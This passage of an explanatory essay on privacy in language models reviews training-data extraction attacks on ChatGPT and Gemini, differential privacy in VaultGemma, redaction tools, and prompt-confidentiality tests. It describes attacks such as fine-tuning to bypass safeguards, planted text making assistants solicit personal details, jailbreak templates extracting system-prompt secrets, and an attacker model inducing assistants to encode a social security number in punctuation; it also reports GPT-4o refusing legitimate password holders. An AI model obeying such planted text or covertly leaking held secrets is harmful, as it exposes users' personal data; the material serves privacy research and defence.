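The team then found a repetitive task that ChatGPT would eventually stop performing and start writing unrelated text instead. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the web, at 150 times the rate seen with ordinary prompts. Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The published version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171. The longest passage ran to over 4,000 characters.

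The researchers found this prompt by hand, without gradient-based optimisation, although small variations in it changed the yield more than a hundredfold. They suspect that long repetition acts much like the marker between documents in pretraining, causing the model to start a new text. The prompt also didn't ask for anything private, so it contained no request that the model had been trained to refuse.

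In a sample of 15,000 replies, Nasr and colleagues found that 16.9% contained personal data that also appeared in the web corpora, including phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. One reply reproduced somebody's email signature with their contact details. The published version gives a lower figure, 9.5% of 15,309 replies, but this covers only strings that look like phone numbers or email addresses, real or not.

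The 16.9% is better evidence of leakage, though short strings, unlike 50-token passages, can match by chance. If the corpora held 100 million different ten-digit phone numbers, a randomly invented number would match one of them 1% of the time. An invented email address that combined a common name with a large provider's domain would match much more often.

### What OpenAI changed and what stayed in the weights

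The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Afterwards, ChatGPT began to flag such requests as a breach of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Nasr and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that this attack has been patched but the general problem is unsolved.

Blocking one kind of request doesn't remove anything from the weights, and the 2025 paper includes a second attack that such a block wouldn't stop. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train OpenAI's chat models to continue text instead of holding a conversation, and trained the open model Llama 2 to do the same. The training set was 1,000 passages that the first attack had extracted, and the team counted only copied passages that weren't in this set. The table gives the share of 1,000 completions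 that contained a copied passage.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 3.7% |

GPT-4 resisted the repetitive prompt, but $30 worth of fine-tuning was enough to make it output memorised text. The failure of the first attack therefore didn't show that GPT-4 had memorised little or that its safeguards worked. Fine-tuning probably misses some memorised text too, because the version of Llama 2 without chat training copied a passage in 9.6% of completions, more than the chat version did after fine-tuning.

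The fine-tuned models' output contained very little personal data, with phone numbers or email addresses in three completions from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. The amount of text a model copies is therefore a poor guide to how many people's details will appear in its output.

A further experiment in the 2023 preprint shows that a standard test can badly underestimate how much a model has memorised. The team took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already produced, gave it the beginning of each and asked for the next 50 tokens. ChatGPT got 3.5% right, while the sister model without chat training got 75% right. An evaluator who relied on this test would have thought ChatGPT quite safe, even though it had memorised the text and its chat training mostly kept that text from appearing.

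One extracted passage, once verified, proves that a deployed system leaks. The main difficulty with judging such a system by its behaviour is that when a test extracts nothing, an outsider generally can't tell why. The model may never have memorised the text, its refusal training may have worked, a filter may have caught the reply, or the tester may have tried the wrong prompt.

Later models and those from other companies leak too. The repetitive prompt made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro abandon its task in 44% of 3,750 replies, and these contained text from 23 identifiable training documents. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that, in tests from August and September 2025, extraction of copyrighted text remained a risk despite safeguards in the models and the systems around them. GPT-4.1 was among the more resistant models. Extraction took many more attempts, and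 in one case the model refused to continue after producing about 4% of a book. Books are much longer than phone numbers and exist in many copies, so these results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could extract a private person's details.

### Strangers' phone numbers

In 2026, reporters described chatbots giving out people's phone numbers to users who weren't attacking the systems. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…*, describes a man who kept hearing from customers of beauty clinics and online pharmacies because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) adds details from the newspaper *El País*. The man, a Spanish engineer identified only as Fernando, received at least eight calls and messages between August and October. The first came from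 a woman seeking a refund from a pharmacy, who sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash listed his number as the pharmacy's. Most of the contacts he could trace resulted from Gemini's answers, and one resulted from ChatGPT's.

Nobody has established where the number came from. An ordinary web search for it found nothing, which is weak evidence that the assistants didn't look it up, though their search tools may reach other pages. Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have been on business pages in the training data. Google suggested that Gemini had made it up. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, also thinks this is possible and points out that language models don't choose digits evenly, so some invented numbers come up repeatedly.

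The assistants are unlikely to have repeated the number just by inventing numbers uniformly at random. Suppose they had made up ten million Spanish mobile numbers for users who then called them, each drawn from 100 million equally likely possibilities. The chance that any number would come up eight or more times is about 1 in 44,000. So either the models had learned the number from somewhere or they tend to produce its digits for some other reason. Two companies' models were involved, which slightly suggests a shared source, such as a web page that both companies had crawled, but a single reply from ChatGPT is weak evidence.

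Fernando would have received the same calls however the model came to produce his number. If the model simply tended to generate those digits, the number would have come up just as often had it never been in the training data, and DP would have had nothing to protect. If it came from old business directories, it was probably on many pages, and a DP guarantee for each page would have protected him little.

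Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review* had reported similar cases in May 2026, including a software developer in Israel who got customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) followed up with its reporter's own test of several chatbots, and calls the idea that such details come from training data an assumption. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) confirms that Guo's article drew on research by one of the lab's doctoral students and her collaborators, who study how people can use chatbots to find personal information. An assistant with a search tool may find a number that its model never memorised, so such disclosures are weak evidence about training unless someone repeats the question with search switched off.

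### What VaultGemma's test can establish

Outsiders know roughly what commercial assistants leak, but not what protection their training gave. For *VaultGemma*, by contrast, Google has published both the privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens) and the weights, so anyone can attack the model using gradients. At its release, the one-billion-parameter model was the largest open model trained with DP from the start.

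Google tested it for memorisation with about a million passages from the training data. The team gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it wrote the next 50 exactly or with differences of at most 10%. It never did. Every Gemma model that Google had trained without DP reproduced some passages in this test, although the rate fell with each generation, including from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

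Gemma 2 is the fairer comparison, because VaultGemma shares its training data and its older training recipe. Google filtered certain personal information out of that data for both, so filtering can't explain the difference. VaultGemma is smaller than the Gemma 2 models, which would reduce memorisation somewhat. It is also less capable, but that alone doesn't prevent a model from leaking. The largest GPT-2 model performs about as well as VaultGemma on standard benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues found that 0.135% of the tokens it generated belonged to copied passages. Their test was different, though, and GPT-2 was trained on a much smaller corpus.

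Google tested VaultGemma with the true beginnings of training passages, without optimising the prompts or searching for better ones. Such prompts were almost useless against ChatGPT, but VaultGemma had no chat training that could keep memorised text from appearing. Results for GPT-Neo 6B, which also had no chat training, give some idea of what Google's test could miss. Of the 5,628 passages that GPT-Neo 6B had memorised by at least one of two tests, 618 (11%) came out only when the prompt was something other than the true beginning. Different prompts might therefore extract some text from VaultGemma, but probably not a large amount that Google's test missed entirely.

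Finding nothing in a million passages also does not rule out rare leaks. If those passages had been a random sample of the training data, the result would show with 95% confidence that the model reproduces fewer than about three in a million. But the training data contains roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so the model could still reproduce up to about 38,000 of them. The test also did not specifically measure leaks of personal data. Few passages in a random sample of web text will contain a private phone number, and a correct phone number in an otherwise inaccurate continuation would not count as a match.

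The guarantee covers what the test could not, but it is weaker for documents that Google included more than once. The training mix repeats the better sources, and a single document can appear up to seven times, though for most sources the figure is below three. A person can't find out how many times a page about them was included. Since each copy is a separate unit, seven copies of the rowing club's page would give Ilse Varga's line a combined ε of 14. The cap on extracting a random nine-digit number would then be 0.12% instead of 7.5 in a billion. For a phone number with only four unknown digits, it would be above 99%, so the guarantee would hardly limit the attacker.

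Other developers can also undo some of the benefit, since VaultGemma leaked planted secrets after fine-tuning without DP.

### The cost in computing

DP-SGD adds noise before averaging over the batch, so the noise's effect on learning depends on the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. For VaultGemma this ratio is 0.614 / 518,000, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. With the same noise multiplier and batches of 1,000 sequences, the noise in each update would have been 518 times as large.

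Google fitted scaling laws to predict how good a private model would be for a given size, number of steps and noise-to-batch ratio. For each combination of size and ratio, the team trained seven models with different learning rates and used a parabola through their losses to estimate the best rate. They also made five runs of different lengths and fitted the curve

L = E + A/T^α

where L is the loss after T steps, E is the loss that the model would approach with unlimited training, and A and α describe how fast it gets there. From these curves they estimated the loss for combinations that they hadn't tried. The prediction for the final model was within 1% of the actual loss, so a developer can now work out quite accurately what a private model will cost before paying for it.

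Training took a lot of computation for such a small model. It ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with each chip processing 64 batches of four sequences per step. The full run processed about 53 trillion tokens.

Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to reduce the computation needed for batches of this size. The sequence is also the unit of privacy, so this narrowed what the guarantee protects. A long document about one person now spans more units.

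### The cost in knowledge

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size but was trained without DP, and with a GPT-2 model from 2019. The table shows percentage scores on four standard tests: easy science questions (ARC-E), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), social situations (SIQA) and trivia (TriviaQA).

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
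|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. DP may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe. But the test results fit what one would expect from DP. VaultGemma is only three points behind on social situations, where many examples teach the same lesson, while on trivia it gets little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's score. A trivia answer is often an isolated fact, and DP-SGD limits the learning of an obscure date just as it does a private phone number.

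A model that hasn't learned a fact may still make claims about it. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* measured this by having models write the text of Wikipedia articles from their titles. A second model split each text into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the article supported.

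| Topic of the articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

The Gemma 2 version compared here was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. The most discouraging result is in the science row, where VaultGemma and GPT-2 XL did about equally well. The science articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma's training data probably included them, while GPT-2 XL's couldn't have.

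Fine-tuning with DP did less damage, but the model also learned less. The same study fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that were new to it. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims on the AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. With DP, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at the stricter setting the model seems to have learned nothing measurable about these topics. The fine-tuning did not affect what GPT-J already knew from pretraining.

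The automatic checker makes mistakes, so people also rated some of the claims. In a comparison of only 15 topics, limited to articles where both models had scored at least 50%, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the DP model at ε = 16. Perplexity, the usual measure of how much DP degrades a model, would not have revealed this problem. On the science articles, the DP model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model but still got more facts wrong.

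This probably happens because the noise flattens the model's predictions. Where an ordinary model puts most of its probability on one next token, a DP model spreads it over more candidates, and some of the extra ones are false.

The study tested how often a fact must recur before a model learns it by training GPT-2 on made-up facts about the capitals of fictional places, with 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even facts that occurred only once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 copies per pass to learn a fact. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, although it had been trained on the most common ones 900 times. These thresholds come from a very small dataset with five facts at each frequency, and they can't be universal, since VaultGemma answers some trivia questions at ε = 2. Its huge batches let it learn from repetition that noise would obscure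 in a smaller run. But the experiment does fit the earlier finding that models trained at ε = 5 reproduced no planted secret with fifty copies, because the noise hinders learning of repeated information whether it is private or public.

A private model asked for the rowing club's booking line may well produce a wrong number with the right area code. If that number belongs to somebody, they will get the club's calls, as Fernando got the pharmacy's. DP doesn't prevent this, because the model didn't use the stranger's record to produce the number. Refusal training might help, though the hallucination study didn't test models trained to express uncertainty. A developer could train a private model to decline to give numbers it hasn't learned, and if the training examples contain no private data, the DP guarantee is unchanged.

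## Personal data that the guarantee does not cover

A DP guarantee applies to one training run on one dataset, divided into units of a stated size. It does not protect someone whose phone number the model generates by chance. Many people's real data also falls outside the guarantee, because it appears in many units, because the model learned it at another stage of training or received it after training, or because the model can deduce it from general knowledge.

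### Protecting a record or a person

Suppose a company trains a model on emails, 12 of which contain Ilse Varga's number. She wrote three of those emails, and nine other club members wrote one each. The table compares three guarantees, all with ε = 2, assuming that each email fills one training sequence.

| Unit of privacy | What counts as one unit | Units containing her number | Combined ε for her number |
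|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One email | 12 | 24 |
| User | All emails by one author | 10 | 20 |
| Secret | All emails containing the number | 1 | 2 |

Per-user protection works well for facts that only she wrote about. Without the other nine emails, it would give her number ε = 2, compared with 6 under per-sequence protection. But it covers only the text a person wrote, and other people wrote much of what a corpus contains about her.

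*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) develops a guarantee for each secret. In its example, a trading company fine-tunes a code-completion model on its own code and doesn't want employees to prompt the model for another team's algorithms. The company lists its secrets and marks which files contain each one. For each secret, it assumes that an attacker's chance of guessing the secret before using the model is at most p, and chooses a limit r on the attacker's chance of reconstructing it with the model. The company can set a much lower r for a valuable algorithm than for a file of routine utilities.

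Secrets that appear in many files need more noise than those in only one. DP-SGD adds the same noise for all of them, so a few widely copied secrets can raise the noise enough to spoil the whole training run. The team's algorithm draws files containing such secrets less often. In tests, it needed about an eighth of the noise that DP-SGD needed on the whole dataset, and its loss on test data was about 7.5% lower.

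This guarantee doesn't hide that a secret exists or which files contain it. It also depends on someone finding all of those files. Ganesh and colleagues call this perhaps the most challenging part, and they did not test it. Web text lacks the import statements and edit history that show where an algorithm may have spread in a company's code. If 5,000 pages carried Ilse Varga's number and a scanner found 98% of them, the guarantee would not cover the other 100.

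### Before and after private training

Private fine-tuning usually starts from weights trained by somebody else without DP. The guarantee compares fine-tuning with and without one record, and both start from the same weights. If those weights already contain Ilse Varga's number, the fine-tuned model may output it either way, and the guarantee still holds. A model can therefore protect a hospital's letters at a very small ε and still output phone numbers from the web. This probably explains some of the Enron phone numbers that Keum and colleagues recovered from a model fine-tuned with DP.

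People whose personal data appears in pretraining text may not want a model to learn it, even though developers often call the text public because anyone can download it. Ilse Varga's number may be on an old page that nobody visits, and a chatbot that supplies it to anyone who types her name makes it much easier to find. A developer who advertises the fine-tuned model as private without saying which data the guarantee covers will mislead people about the pretraining text.

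If a developer trains a model with differential privacy and later trains it further without it, the earlier data stays protected unless the developer uses it again, but the new data gets no protection. This is why VaultGemma leaked secrets that Noor and colleagues planted in its fine-tuning data.

Conversations with users are a common source of new training data, and outsiders can influence what those conversations contain. In *VORTEXPIA*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted text in outside material that an assistant reads while working, which made the assistant ask its user for personal details. The attack scored 90.9% on Qwen2.5-72B. Two language models, one of them Qwen2.5-72B itself, produced the score by rating how many questions the assistant asked, how sensitive they were and how likely a user was to answer. No real user disclosed anything, so the actual disclosure rate is unknown.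 But if users did answer and the developer later trained on the conversations without DP, their answers would have no formal protection.

### Redacting the training data

A developer can remove personal data before training, which helps with both repeated data and data the guarantee does not cover. OpenAI (2026) published detailed error rates for one tool of this kind, Privacy Filter, a small open model that marks personal data in text. OpenAI says it uses a specially tuned version in its own workflows.

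On the main benchmark, a set of synthetic text in several languages, the tool found 98% of the tokens in personal data. On legal and medical questions it found only 79.5% until OpenAI tuned it on a tenth of the available training examples, which raised the figure to 96%. The tool also depends heavily on clues such as the words "my home number". The table gives the share of personal data it found in short English examples.

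| Position of the clue | All categories | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the personal data | 86.3% | 91.9% |
| After the personal data | 70.5% | 57.4% |
| No clue | 58.4% | 31.8% |

The club's line, "Ilse Varga, treasurer, 555-0147", has a name and a role next to the number but no word like "phone", so the rate for such lines could be anywhere in this range. A number without any clue is the most likely to be missed by redaction but also the least harmful, because a model that memorises it may not connect it with anyone.

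If fifty pages contained her number and the tool missed each copy independently 8.1% of the time, about four copies would remain, and DP-SGD would have much less repetition to handle. But copies of the same line contain the same clues, so the errors are unlikely to be independent, and the tool might remove nearly all the copies or nearly none. Removing duplicate passages as well would reduce the risk that one mistake leaves fifty copies.

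Redaction also removes text that a model could usefully learn. On the legal and medical questions, only 41.4% of the tokens that the untuned tool marked were labelled as personal data in the dataset. Those labels cover only the person asking the question, so some of the other marked tokens were personal data too, but a developer still can't assume that the tool would leave the club's booking line in place. OpenAI warns against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymity.

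### Data in the prompt

An assistant often works with personal data that was never in its training set, such as data in the system prompt, a retrieved document, its stored memories or the output of a tool. Its reply depends on this context as well as on the weights. DP limits how the reply can change when one training record changes and the context stays the same. It does not limit how the reply changes with the context, so a model trained with perfect privacy could still copy a social security number from its prompt.

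Developers mostly rely on instructions and refusal to protect such data. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested this with 12 models and 500 made-up scenarios. The system prompt contained a password and confidential information, and told the model to reveal the information only to users who gave the password. The table gives results for six of the models, for ordinary requests and for requests inside a fixed, hand-written jailbreak template.

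| Model | Withheld without password, ordinary | Withheld without password, jailbreak | Revealed with password, ordinary | Revealed with password, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 50.6% | 58.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.4% | 15.0% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 97.8% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 83.4% | 37.8% |
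| o3 | 100% | 100% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

GPT-4o also turned away most users who had the password if their request used the template, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained such models to refuse anything in a recognisable jailbreak format. The o3 model did much better, withholding the information every time while still serving 90.2% of the users with a password. Even so, no leaks in 500 attempts is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.6% for further requests of the same kind.

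Prompt optimisation was again less effective than the template. GCG, the gradient-guided search, reduced Llama 3 8B's withholding rate only to 84.8%. A method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request did better on some models. It reduced Qwen3 8B's rate from 85.8% to 30.2%, but GPT-4o's only to 99.6%.

The test counted a leak only if the final answer contained the exact password or the exact confidential text. The models' written reasoning often contained the confidential information too, so a developer who shows that reasoning to users would leak more than the test counted.

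### Secrets that leak without appearing in the text

A reply can also reveal a number that it doesn't contain. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret. All eight refused to reveal it when asked. The team then made harmless requests, such as one for a list of numbers, and trained a smaller model to work out the secret from the replies. They trained it on replies for which they had chosen the secret themselves.

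The attack recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it succeeded 82% of the time with Claude and 44% with Gemini, whereas random guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. These rates are for the best combination of request and decoding method, so they somewhat overstate the attack's success. With two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, it never did better than chance on secrets of four digits or more.

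This probably happens because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. If a model keeps the number 47 secret and otherwise picks two-digit numbers with equal probability, then after 1,000 picks 47 will be missing, while the chance that at least one other number is also missing is only about 0.4%. Real models avoid the secret less strictly and don't choose the other numbers with equal probability, but a trained decoder can allow for that. When Fairoze and colleagues placed other numbers of the same length in the context, they could recover only the protected one.

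A stronger instruction to protect the number can therefore make it easier to recover. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits recovered rose from 5%, no better than guessing, under a one-line instruction to 64% under a long confidentiality policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret almost completely and leaked strongly under every wording.

The team also tested whether replies reveal facts in an assistant's memory, such as a health condition. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, a trained classifier detected 14.0% of the facts that were present, compared with 8.2% for a language model that looked for explicit mentions. The improvement is modest, and the test covered the memories of one made-up user.

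In the most realistic experiment, an attacker tried to obtain a social security number from personal assistants built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each assistant had a file with a random nine-digit number, in most trials among up to 256,000 tokens of other personal material. Another model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote messages meant to make the assistant encode the first digit in its punctuation. A fixed follow-up message then asked for the other eight digits. There were 70 trials for each assistant.

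| Model | First digit recovered | Whole number recovered | Number also appeared in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 of 70 (97%) | 52 of 70 (74%) | 69 of 70 (99%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 of 70 (89%) | 29 of 70 (41%) | 0 of 70 |

As a control, the team asked each assistant for the number directly in 350 queries and never obtained any part of it. An evaluator who tried only direct requests would have thought both assistants were safe.

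An output filter, which checks a reply before anybody sees it, could have stopped many of the leaks from Claude if it checked all the text the assistant produced. It would have found no number in Gemini's output. Filters also miss some personal data in simpler disguises. OpenAI found that Privacy Filter caught 67.4% of personal data when the digits were spelled out as words and 63.1% when the text had unusual spacing. Fairoze and colleagues argue that any particular filter becomes one more condition for the attacker's search to satisfy.

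### Differential privacy at answering time

DP can also protect users from the company that runs a model, by adding noise to each prompt before it leaves the user's device. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* why this works poorly for language. If the unit of privacy is a whole conversation, the noise ruins the prompt. If it is a single word, the rest of the prompt may still reveal what the noise was meant to hide, and replacing a drug's name with that of a similar drug still gives away the user's likely illness. The team examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts, and none used DP.

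A different approach would protect the data that an assistant holds from the people it communicates with. Any set T of replies would have to be almost equally likely whatever the secret was. For any two possible secrets z and z′,

Pr[reply in T, given secret z] ≤ e^ε Pr[reply in T, given secret z′] + δ

With a small ε and δ, this would defeat the attack on social security numbers, because no punctuation pattern could depend much on the digits. It would also make the assistant useless for filling in a tax form. With δ = 0, the chance of writing the right nine-digit number is at most e^ε divided by a billion. To get it right 95% of the time, the assistant would need an ε of at least 20.7, which is too large for the guarantee to protect the number from anyone.

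Longer replies increase the total privacy loss, because the model uses the private context again for each token. At ε = 0.1 per token, simple addition gives a total of 20 for a 200-token reply. Retrieved documents are a more promising case if the answer depends on what many of them have in common. The noise would hide a fact that appears in only one document, just as it hides a rare fact in private training.

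Keeping a secret away from the model is often simpler, and no prompt, however well optimised, can extract data the model never received. An ordinary program can check a password before adding a confidential record to the context. It can also replace a placeholder in the model's output with the social security number a form needs.

### Traits deduced from general patterns

Suppose Ilse Varga mentions in a public post that she injects insulin before races, and someone pastes the post into a chatbot and asks what illness its author has. The model answers that she probably has diabetes, because thousands of texts connect insulin with diabetes. It would give the same answer if none of her own writing had been in its training data. A model could avoid this deduction only if it had not learned that insulin treats diabetes. DP permits the deduction by design, because the purpose of private training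 is to learn what many records have in common.

The other safeguards offer little protection here either. Removing her name from the training data has no effect, because the attacker supplies the post. Privacy Filter marks eight categories of data, including names, phone numbers and account numbers, but none for health, religion or sexual orientation. A model can learn to refuse to speculate about named people, which may deter casual users, but an attacker can delete the name, ask about an anonymous author, and put the name back afterwards.

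Deductions can also be wrong. A false statement about someone's health or sexuality can harm them as much as a true one, and the DP guarantee is the same for both.

### The objection from social context

A broader criticism is that neither DP nor redaction fully matches the privacy expectations of people whose text a model learns from. The 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues cites *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* for this finding.

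The 2026 paper on prompts by Ganesh and colleagues discusses contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by who shares what with whom, for what purpose and on what terms. Under this theory, the club secretary may give Ilse Varga's number to a member who is collecting her from the station, but it would be inappropriate for a chatbot to give the same number to an angry stranger. No value of ε can distinguish these cases, because ε measures the influence of a record, not whether a disclosure is appropriate.

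Defenders of DP can reply that it was never meant to settle that question. DP limits the effect of one unit of data, and people have to decide separately which data a model should learn and who should be able to query it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the critics have found a flaw in the theorem, but a weaker defence of a company that tells the public its model "preserves privacy", because most people would take that to cover the stranger's request.

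Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that most software implementations of the contextual approach apply fixed rules, often by redacting prompts, and so lose the sensitivity to context that made the theory attractive. They recommend separate systems for separate purposes, such as a health assistant that keeps its data apart from a general chatbot. This reduces the amount of personal data that any one attacker can reach, but it doesn't limit what a prompt can extract from either system.

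### What official guidance asks of privacy claims

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) as SP 800-226. As an example of a claim that needs scrutiny, NIST gives a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database.

NIST represents the parts of a DP claim as a pyramid, with the value of ε at the top, factors that can undermine the guarantee (such as poor security) in the middle, and data collection at the bottom. Each part depends on those below it, so anyone judging a claim has to examine them all. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226* lists the unit of privacy among these parts. By this standard, "trained with ε = 2" is incomplete even if true, because a reader also needs to know what counts as one unit, how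 often the developer included the same document, and which stages of training the figure covers.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep data protection law consistent across Europe. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The chance of extracting personal data directly from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries must both be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach.

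Refusal training alone can't meet this standard if the weights are public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that measures affecting a model's outputs may make queries less revealing without reducing the risk of direct extraction. It also says that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Differential privacy is among the training methods that regulators should look for, but no single measure is conclusive.

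A DP guarantee can be strong evidence of protection for some people in a dataset and almost worthless for others. If a random nine-digit account number appears in a single record, ε = 2 and a tiny δ cap the chance of extracting it at a level a regulator would presumably consider insignificant. A regulator could not rely on the same guarantee for a phone number that appears on 5,000 pages, and the EDPB's test applies to every person. The EDPB's opinion also counts personal data inferred statistically from a model, even if it is inaccurate, so an inference that DP allows could still prevent the model from counting as anonymous.

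Even if a model is anonymous, European data protection law applies to personal data that a company collects and processes while running it, including data that users provide after release. If a developer claims anonymity but can't show a regulator that its measures work, the regulator may conclude that the developer has failed in its legal duty to demonstrate compliance.
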